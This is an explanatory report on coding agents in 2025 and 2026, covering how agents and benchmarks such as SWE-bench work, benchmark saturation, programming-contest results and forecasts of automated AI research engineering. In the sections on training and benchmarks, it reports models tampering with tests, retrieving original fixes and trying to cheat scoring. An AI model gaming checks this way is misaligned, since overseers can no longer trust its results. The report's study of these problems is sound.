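# Coding agents in 2025 and 2026 as evidence on when AI could automate AI research engineering

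## What coding agents do and why forecasters watch them

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until a software task is done. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, both released one in the spring of 2025, and by late 2026 agents could finish many tasks that take a professional programmer hours. These companies also employ research engineers to build, run and debug AI experiments and training systems, as distinct from choosing which experiments to run. Much of that job is programming. People who forecast powerful AI watch coding agents closely because they reason that if agents took over this job, AI research would speed up, and so would the improvement of AI itself. That argument has several steps, though, and people can easily mistake evidence for one step for support for the whole argument.

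### How a coding agent works

The language model in a coding agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, gives the model its tools (a command line, a file editor, perhaps web search), runs the commands the model writes, and selects the text the model receives next. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which studies the source code of eleven coding agents, starts from the equation agent = model + harness.

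OpenAI's Codex is a typical coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. To fix a bug, the agent might search the code, open a file, run a test, get an error, edit two lines and run the test again, then keep editing and testing if there is another error. The loop stops when the model replies with a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it grows too long.

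A harness can be very small. Barbaste and colleagues point to mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and a single tool. Its makers report bug-fixing scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the comparison is loose because the models and dates differed. But *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes paired trials, with the same model and tasks, in which changing the harness changed what the agent accomplished. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

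Coding agents get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Software suits this well because a computer can do the scoring. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer of the Qwen models makes training tasks from pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit to a shared project. The developer takes a pull request that fixed a reported problem, separates the fix from its tests, and returns the project to its broken state. It then checks that the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The model gets the problem description and the broken code, and its reward depends on whether the tests pass. In the training run for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), each batch had 64 attempts at each of 16 such problems, and a computer scored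 all 1,024 attempts.

Passing the tests is only a proxy for what the programmer wanted, and models learn to exploit the difference during training. The Qwen Team found its model retrieving the original fix from the internet and tampering with the tests. Across three benchmark variants, the rate of "solutions" obtained this way was 28.57%. After the team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour, that rate fell to 0.56%, while the rate of legitimate solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. So the problem can be at least partly fixed where tests exist, but the remedy is less clear for work without them. According to MIT Technology Review, as cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing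 a new research direction.

### Progress from early 2025 to December 2026

Forecasters usually track this progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success rate against human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%, and they found it doubling about every seven months from 2019. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. The human used for comparison is something like a new hire, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour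 horizon does not amount to a day's work by someone who knows the project. Data on long tasks are also sparse. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, 31 of them took eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

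In March 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Codex came out in April and Anthropic's Claude Code soon after. By February 2026 Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year, according to AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That same month Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours. One forecaster, whose median guess for the end of the year had been 24 hours, responded with an essay called *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, but cautioned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. In May METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few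 days. OpenAI's later figures on everyday work are more modest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. In November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

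### A research engineer's week

An engineer's team might want to know whether training a model on the same text in a different order would let it learn as much with less computing power.

On Monday she implements the idea, which is all coding. On Tuesday a count looks slightly low to her, and she finds that the data pipeline, the software that cleans the training text and feeds it to the model, has been silently dropping long documents. The repair is coding, but noticing the low count was not. On Wednesday she writes a script to launch a small training run. She also has to decide how many chips to take away from other people's experiments, which isn't coding. On Thursday the model is learning more slowly than it should, so she reads logs and tests one guess after another with quick checks. It takes her all day to find the one line of code that needs fixing. On Friday she reports her results.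 Making the charts is coding, but she also has to judge whether the result would hold up in a run a hundred times larger and whether finding out is worth the computing power. That takes what AI researchers call research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run and judging what their results mean.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into much the same parts: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes most of the programming), running them, and analysing the results. A cruder division has had more influence on forecasting. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, separates experiment implementation, which is coding, running and monitoring experiments, from experiment selection, which is having ideas, ranking them and interpreting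 results. By this division, nearly everything before Friday is implementation, including Thursday's detective work, so "coding" in these forecasts covers more than writing code.

OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Programming is therefore not always the easier part of the work for agents, and they can evidently do some kinds of it but not others. This is also a reason not to read too much into the share of a company's code that AI writes.

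### Three milestones

Forecasters have tried to define precisely what it would mean for AI to take over this work, and the strictest definition for coding is the superhuman coder of AI 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI system that a company could use, with 5% of its computing budget, to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must on average accomplish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must also cover every human researcher's area of expertise.

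The definition covers "experiment implementation but not ideation/prioritization". A superhuman coder could finish the engineer's Monday tasks in minutes and still be no help in deciding whether her team had picked the right question. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that elite human scientists would still direct the work at this stage, each with a large team of agents. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but the definition doesn't require this.

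The same circle of forecasters, now called AI Futures, adopted a weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, in December 2025. A leading AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the forecasting model of AI Futures (2025), this means that AI running on 5% of the company's computing power, without human coders, gets as much done as the human coders would without AI. This definition has no factors of 30. It also doesn't consider people and AI working together, as they do at companies now, so a company could reach the milestone and still have good reason to keep its engineers.

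The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone adds ideas and priorities. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland defined it as AI that does the job of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times faster and with 30 times as many copies. AI Futures later dropped the multiples. Under its newer definition, the AI must qualify as an Automated Coder and, using 1% of the company's computing power, match the research taste of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one. Roughly, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be at or very near the Superhuman AI Researcher level, because people are bad at guessing which skills will prove hard for machines. One result from November 2026 suggests that a gap remains. According to Newsroom America, METR asked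 models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

### From better agents to faster AI progress

The case for expecting coding agents to speed up AI progress runs in five steps.

1. Agents get better at software tasks. Benchmarks and programming contests test this directly. Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, so the evidence is thickest here.
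2. The skill carries over to research engineering. This calls for tests that pit agents against human experts on machine-learning problems, open-ended research trials, and records of real work. The records give some reason for doubt. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, benchmark-based time horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes on its internal work, although he compares against horizons that others inferred from a broader index of test scores.
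3. Engineering becomes cheap and fast. Randomized experiments, which compare developers' work with and without AI, bear on the speed, and company records bear on both. Cheapness is not a given: Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports researchers running up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day.
4. Research speeds up. Staff surveys, economic models and METR's outside assessment inside Anthropic bear on this. Experiments take time to run however quickly somebody writes the code, and for that reason Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a hundredfold speed-up in coding would make AI software improve only about five times as fast.
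5. AI improves faster. The outside assessment and the economic models apply here too, and forecasts of dates try to put all five steps together.

If forecasters could observe the last step directly, they would not need to prove the other four. People outside the companies mostly can't observe it, so much of the argument rests on benchmarks.

People describe the size of these effects as uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the useful output of a worker or group. The word can refer to coding alone, all research labour, or overall AI progress, and these senses are easy to confuse. Lifland and Jurkovic's guesses from April 2025 show how much they can differ. They imagined agents that make many AI researchers 50% more productive, an uplift of 1.5 to research labour. Since experiments still have to wait for computing power, they supposed that algorithms would improve only 15% faster. Jurkovic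 also assumed that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024. If the other half continues at the same pace, overall progress speeds up by only 7.5%, an uplift of 1.075.

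## Software-engineering benchmarks and their saturation

Most of the evidence that agents have become better at programming comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a way of scoring the answers. The standard benchmark for coding agents was SWE-bench, and later its successors. The best model solved about 2% of the original SWE-bench tasks in 2023, and the best score on a cleaned-up selection of them was 95.5% in June 2026. But by then OpenAI, which had organised the clean-up, had stopped reporting its own scores on the selection because it had found faulty tests and signs that models had memorised the answers.

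### From a bug report to a score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users post "issues" there, which are bug reports or feature requests, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept only the tasks where at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. That left 2,294 tasks.

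The model receives the text of the issue and the project's pre-fix code, which averages 438,000 lines, but it doesn't see the tests. To solve the task, it has to edit the code so that the failing tests pass, without breaking the tests of features that already worked, and there is no partial credit.

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". According to the error message, the function had tried to use a variable before giving it a value. An agent has to find the function, work out how this input reaches the faulty line, and repair the logic. The scoring program then runs a hidden test, which gives kernS the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1). If this test passes and SymPy's other tests still pass, the agent has solved the task.

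OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a well-made task and contrasts it with one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The project's developers discussed it and decided to retire the setting with a warning. The hidden test checks for that warning word for word, but the agent never sees the discussion, so it fails if it makes the obvious fix of getting the setting to work.

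To remove tasks like this, OpenAI asked 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped the 68.3% in which any of the three saw a serious problem. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the old tasks had been impossible.

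Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are short. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counts 161 that need changes to just one or two lines.

### The plateau and OpenAI's first audit

In 2023, a search program selected some files for each of these tasks, and the model had to write a fix in one attempt rather than work as an agent. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks this way, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the right files. Better harnesses account for part of the early progress. GPT-4's score on a 300-task version of the benchmark ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

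METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the leading models of early 2025 scored 40% to 52% on SWE-bench Verified. By September, most of the top models scored above 70%, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which introduced a harder benchmark. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

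To find out whether the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified were the fault of the models or of the tests, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

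The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In a task from the code checker Pylint, for example, the tests call a function named get_annotation. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests check for things outside the description. For example, one task is based on a SymPy pull request that fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three although its description covers only one.

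OpenAI also looked for contamination, which is the presence of a test's problems or answers in a model's training data. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details that they could only know from training. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini recited both the fix and the description when given only a task's identification number. So these models had certainly seen some of the tasks before. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

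One case shows how memory can help. The hidden tests for a task from Django, a web framework, require a setting called edit_only that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a setting around version 4.1, and it solved the task. This was one of 31 tasks it solved that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, but Anthropic didn't, and the plateau soon ended. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' documents in June. That score is surprising given the audit, because a model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. Mythos 5 failed only 22 or 23 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed well at what each project's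 developers would do, or the reviewers may have been too quick to call a task unfair. METR has a little evidence for this last possibility. It showed project maintainers some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 Verified issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But the sample was small, and the patches came from older models, whose patches more often fail because they are wrong.

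### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had launched in September 2025. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Deng and colleagues excluded trivial fixes to make it harder. The original fixes average 107 lines across four files, and some tasks could take a professional days.

The researchers also tried to prevent contamination. The 731 public tasks come from projects with "copyleft" licences, which create legal obstacles for companies that want to train on the code. Another 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups, and the researchers keep a further 858 tasks secret so that they can check whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones. To make the tasks fair, people wrote detailed requirements for each one, based on the hidden tests, and where necessary named the functions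 that the tests would call. This deals with the get_annotation problem, but it leaves the agent with little to work out about what the user wants.

In Scale AI's launch results, GPT-5 had the top score on the public tasks, 23.3%, and scored 14.9% on the startups' code. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had reached 80.3% on the public tasks. Better models account for only part of that rise. A revised version of the paper by Deng and colleagues lists GPT-5, on a high reasoning setting, at 41.8% on the same tasks. A different setting or test procedure had apparently added 18.5 points to GPT-5's score, nearly a third of the total rise.

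OpenAI then audited Pro and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

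Many of Pro's faults had also appeared in Verified, but some made tasks too easy. The engineers judged weak tests, which an incomplete fix can pass, to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. So a Pro score can be too high as well as too low, and simply subtracting the broken tasks can't correct it. Answers can also leak during the test. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific AI model, reports that its developers altered Pro's official test environment to stop agents from finding the correct fix in the project's change history.

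### The tests of late 2026

By late 2026 other tests had replaced SWE-bench in some of the main comparisons. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines nine tests into an index, and none of them is a version of SWE-bench. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 instead. OpenAI's September model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also features Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, leads the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, but most of the index's tests aren't about programming.

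Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and its makers have had to replace it quickly. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on version 2.1 in June. The best score on version 3.0 that summer was 43.5%, by Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. By September, OpenAI was using version 4.0.

The scores of three models from the first half of 2026 show the difference between a saturated benchmark and one that is not yet saturated. The FrontierCode pass rates come from the website Agentpedia, and the other figures come from R&D World.

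| Test | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% | 88.6% | not reported |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.0% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| FrontierCode Main | 48.8% | 37.3% | 28.2% |
| FrontierCode Diamond | 30.2% | 14.5% | 6.4% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the three models score within two points of each other, while on FrontierCode Diamond the best passes nearly five times as many tasks as the worst. Benchmarks of very long tasks are also far from saturated. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduces 20 such tasks, and agents process an average of 27 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. The leading agents as of June solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, and agents tried to cheat the scoring in 13.8% of attempts.

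### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even a sound test checks only what the code does. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR asked four maintainers from three of the Verified projects to review 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR did not tell them who or what had written each one.

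The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes, so their judgement is a noisy measure of quality. METR allowed for this by dividing every approval rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches they would accept for 34% of tasks gets a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests weren't good enough to accept, and the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower than their average on the tests. Some patches were merely untidy, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. The gap was about the same when METR required a patch to be only more than 80% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that the maintainers weren't just rejecting patches over minor details.

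METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be smaller for late-2026 models. METR suggests that the gap makes it a little less surprising that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in its early 2025 trial.

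### Mastery or broken tests

The high scores on Verified and Pro may mean that models have mastered this kind of task and there is little left to measure. Alternatively, the tests may have stopped measuring skill, and the latest gains may come from memorization, leaked answers and good guesses about hidden requirements.

Memorisation doesn't convincingly explain most of the climb in scores. GPT-4o had very likely trained on the same public code, yet it failed two thirds of the tasks in Verified. Jimenez and colleagues compared issues from before and after the start of 2023. Most of the models they tested did about equally well on both, but scored too low for this to be strong evidence. Later models may well have memorised more, since they trained after the benchmark became famous. But the three models in the table rank in the same order on Pro as on FrontierCode, a newer test, which would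 be surprising if Pro scores mostly reflected recall.

A model can't get from 81% to 95% on Verified without passing many tasks that experienced engineers considered unfair, and one that does so may be better at programming or just better at knowing what Django's developers did. Most likely, models did learn to do most short, clearly described tasks, and the Verified score stopped being informative somewhere around 80%. This probably happened earlier on Pro, which has a larger share of broken tasks.

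If models have mastered these tasks, AI companies can hand over research engineering changes that take a person less than an hour or so, that somebody has already described, and that tests can check. Research engineers make many such changes. In the week described earlier, Monday's job would qualify if somebody wrote the tests. Tuesday's wouldn't, because nobody had filed an issue about the missing documents, and neither would Thursday's, because no test could have identified the line to fix. Pro's tasks are longer, but they come with detailed requirements, so the model has to do even less to find out what the problem is.

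METR's result also means something different for research code than for a public library. A team that will delete an experiment script in a week doesn't need it to be tidy, so many of the maintainers' objections wouldn't matter. But code that passes its tests and still does the wrong thing is worse in an experiment, because researchers may believe the wrong result, whereas a library's users will eventually complain about the bug.

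If the tests no longer measure ability, neither the earlier plateau in scores nor the later rise from 80% to 95% is a reason to change a forecast of when AI will automate research engineering. Forecasters would have to rely on newer coding tests, on which the best models still failed more than half of the tasks in the summer of 2026, and on tests such as RE-Bench that use machine-learning problems.

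## The programming-contest gold medals of 2025

Programming contests avoid one weakness of SWE-bench and its successors because the organisers write new problems every year, so a model can't have memorised the answers. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at two of the most prestigious contests and came second at a third, and in 2026 they outscored every human at two of the three. OpenAI said it had not trained its gold-level systems specially for those contests, which made the results look like evidence of general programming skill. But in results from September 2025, GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems at one contest and only 23% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks.

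### Three contests and their conditions

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an individual contest for secondary-school students. In 2025 contestants had six problems, each worth 100 points, over two five-hour sessions. They could submit up to 50 programs per problem, and a program that handled only the easier cases earned some of the points. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants get gold, and the 2025 threshold was 438.3 points (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). OpenAI's system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, 2025). It competed in an online track under the same time limit and cap on submissions, and it combined several general models instead of one trained for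 the contest.

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer. At the World Finals in September 2025, 139 teams had five hours for 12 problems. A program counts only if it passes every hidden test, and each wrong submission adds 20 minutes to a team's time if the team later solves that problem. The best team solved 11 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, according to OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5 and an unreleased reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the unreleased model chose which ones to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. The models could run code but had no internet access.

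Google's entry, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 problems, which would have placed it second among the teams. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that the model worked remotely, started ten minutes after the teams and had eight solutions within 45 minutes. The ten included a problem that no human team solved, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts. According to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), both companies had also reached gold level at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, each scoring 35 of 42 points.

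Neither company was an official ICPC contestant. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI sent its programs to an official judge. The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were correct but didn't check how Google's system had produced them. Competitors had doubts about the conditions. One commenter on a blog post by jonathanirvings (2025) quoted a statement that OpenAI's team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". There is little reason to doubt the answers themselves, but the results are only loosely comparable with those of three students sharing a computer.

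The third contest was the heuristic final of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. Contestants have ten hours to find the best approximate solution to a single optimisation problem that is too hard to solve exactly, and they can submit every five minutes. heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that everyone worked on identical hardware. Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, won with 1.81 trillion points. OpenAI's model scored 1.65 trillion and beat all the other finalists. This was a special "Humans vs AI" event that OpenAI sponsored, and the model ran without human help, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. OpenAI didn't reveal which model it was, but heise describes it as specially adapted and comparable to o3, so the claim of no special training is weaker here than for the other two contests.

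### How the systems find their answers

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes in detail the method behind OpenAI's earlier and much weaker entry at the 2024 IOI. OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, which is also used to train coding agents, on problems where tests determine exactly whether a solution passes. The model learns to reason at length, run its code, notice mistakes and try another approach. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, would have ranked in the 11th percentile on the contest website Codeforces. The reasoning model o1 reached the 89th percentile, and o3, which had more of this training, reached the 99.8th.

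For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI's engineers designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs it had also written, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. Programs that behave alike are probably right or wrong together, so the system ranked the groups and spread its 50 submissions per problem among them. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 programs picked at random would have averaged 156 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold threshold. The system had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the procedure didn't select enough of them when submissions were limited to 50.

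o3 needed much less help. OpenAI tested it on the same problems after the contest, drawing about 1,000 programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64 points, again enough for gold. During training o3 had learned to check itself by writing a second program, slow but simple, and comparing its outputs with those of the fast one. At the 2025 ICPC the selection was also largely up to the models. OpenAI's reasoning model picked the submissions, while Google had several Gemini agents each propose a solution, test it, and then revise it in light of all the attempts.

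Other developers soon got similar results with models that anyone can download. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems by generating, grouping and ranking large numbers of programs. By March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a fairly small model, had reached gold level on both the IOI and the ICPC problems.

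### The contests of 2026

AI systems also began to win the heuristic contests. In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in one of AtCoder's regular four-hour contests, ahead of 804 people, at a cost of about $1,300. Its record over all its contests would have ranked it 66th among active competitors.

At the 2026 World Tour Finals, the heuristic problem ran over two days, and the organisers chose one that they thought would favour humans. OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The next day the system also won the algorithm division, where problems have exact answers. OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division in 2025. The system solved all five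 problems and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness, and that six months earlier it could not have solved most of these problems.

At the IOI in August, the best of nearly 400 contestants scored 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). A system from the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 on the same problems under the same time and submission limits. The IOI did not supervise this unofficial run, which used up to 760 NVIDIA chips. In each of the first four rounds, the system wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted 10 that differed from one another, and used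 their scores to guide the next round. In the fifth and last round, it wrote 1,000 per problem.

Unlike OpenAI's entries, NVIDIA's system was built for this contest. Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming.

### A contest problem and a research-engineering task

The table compares the two kinds of contest with the work of the research engineer described earlier.

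| | IOI or ICPC problem | AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | Research-engineering task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 minutes per problem at the IOI, 25 for an ICPC team | 10 hours on one problem | Minutes to weeks |
| Specification | Complete, with examples | Complete, with a scoring rule | Often incomplete; finding the problem may be most of the work |
| Feedback | Exact verdict or partial score | Provisional score | Noisy measurements, sometimes after days |
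| Codebase | One new program | One new program | Changes to a large system that other people use |
| Cost of a wrong attempt | One of 50 submissions, or 20 minutes | A five-minute wait | Computing time, or a false result that colleagues believe |

IOI contestants get example tests and scripts for compiling and running their programs, according to IOI 2025's *Grading Environment*. Engineers often have to write their own before they can start.

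Feedback matters a great deal to these systems. On the 2025 IOI problems, one of NVIDIA's models averaged 304 points with a single attempt and 502 after five rounds of submitting programs and receiving scores. On the ICPC problems, it stopped improving after two rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that this is because the ICPC reports only whether a program passed, which gives the model less information than a score. Feedback in research can be even less informative, because a disappointing result might come from a bad idea, a bug or chance.

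The heuristic final is closer to research engineering than the other two contests. Nobody knows the best possible score, so contestants have to decide whether to keep polishing an approach or abandon it. They measure, guess at what is holding the program back, change something and measure again, much as the engineer did on Thursday when her model was learning too slowly. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the final ranking depends on inputs that the provisional ranking didn't use, so a program tuned too closely to the provisional tests may drop in the final ranking. A researcher takes a similar risk when she picks a method because it did well in small experiments.

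Even so, contestants know exactly what they are trying to maximise, and they can test ideas quickly. Sakana AI's agent called its language models 4,773 times in four hours. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected AI to do badly because a good solution seemed to require insight from experiments. He found no sign of that insight in the agent's logs and thought humans were still better at that part, but the agent won by trying a huge number of variations. That works when each trial takes a little ordinary computing time. If each trial is a training run that ties up scarce chips for days, researchers can't run thousands of them, so choosing the right ones matters much more.

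### Contest skill and real engineering

Lin and Cheng argue that the ICPC tests skills that many scientific and engineering fields need, namely understanding a complex problem, planning a solution and carrying it out without mistakes. The main reason to believe something like this in 2025 was that contest scores had risen quickly without contest-specific training. In one year, OpenAI went from the 49th percentile at the IOI to the 98th and stopped using a model trained specially for the contest.

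There was also some direct evidence that skill at contest programming carried over to software engineering. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o1 scored about 17 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, and o3 another 23 points higher than o1. On 65 projects that involve editing several files, o1 succeeded on its first attempt 64% of the time, roughly 13 points more than GPT-4o. That 13-point gain is modest for a step that took the models from near the bottom of the Codeforces rankings to near the top.

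NVIDIA's experiments show that a developer can raise a model's contest scores without making it better in general. After training on contest problems, a model with 30 billion parameters averaged 291 points on the 2025 IOI with one attempt per problem. NVIDIA's general model, with 550 billion parameters, averaged 273. A gold-level score alone is therefore weak evidence of a model's other abilities. This is a weaker objection to OpenAI's 2025 medals if the company's account of the training is right. OpenAI's research lead, Ahmed El-Kishky, made no large claims for the medals and called the contests "a way to benchmark progress" (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*).

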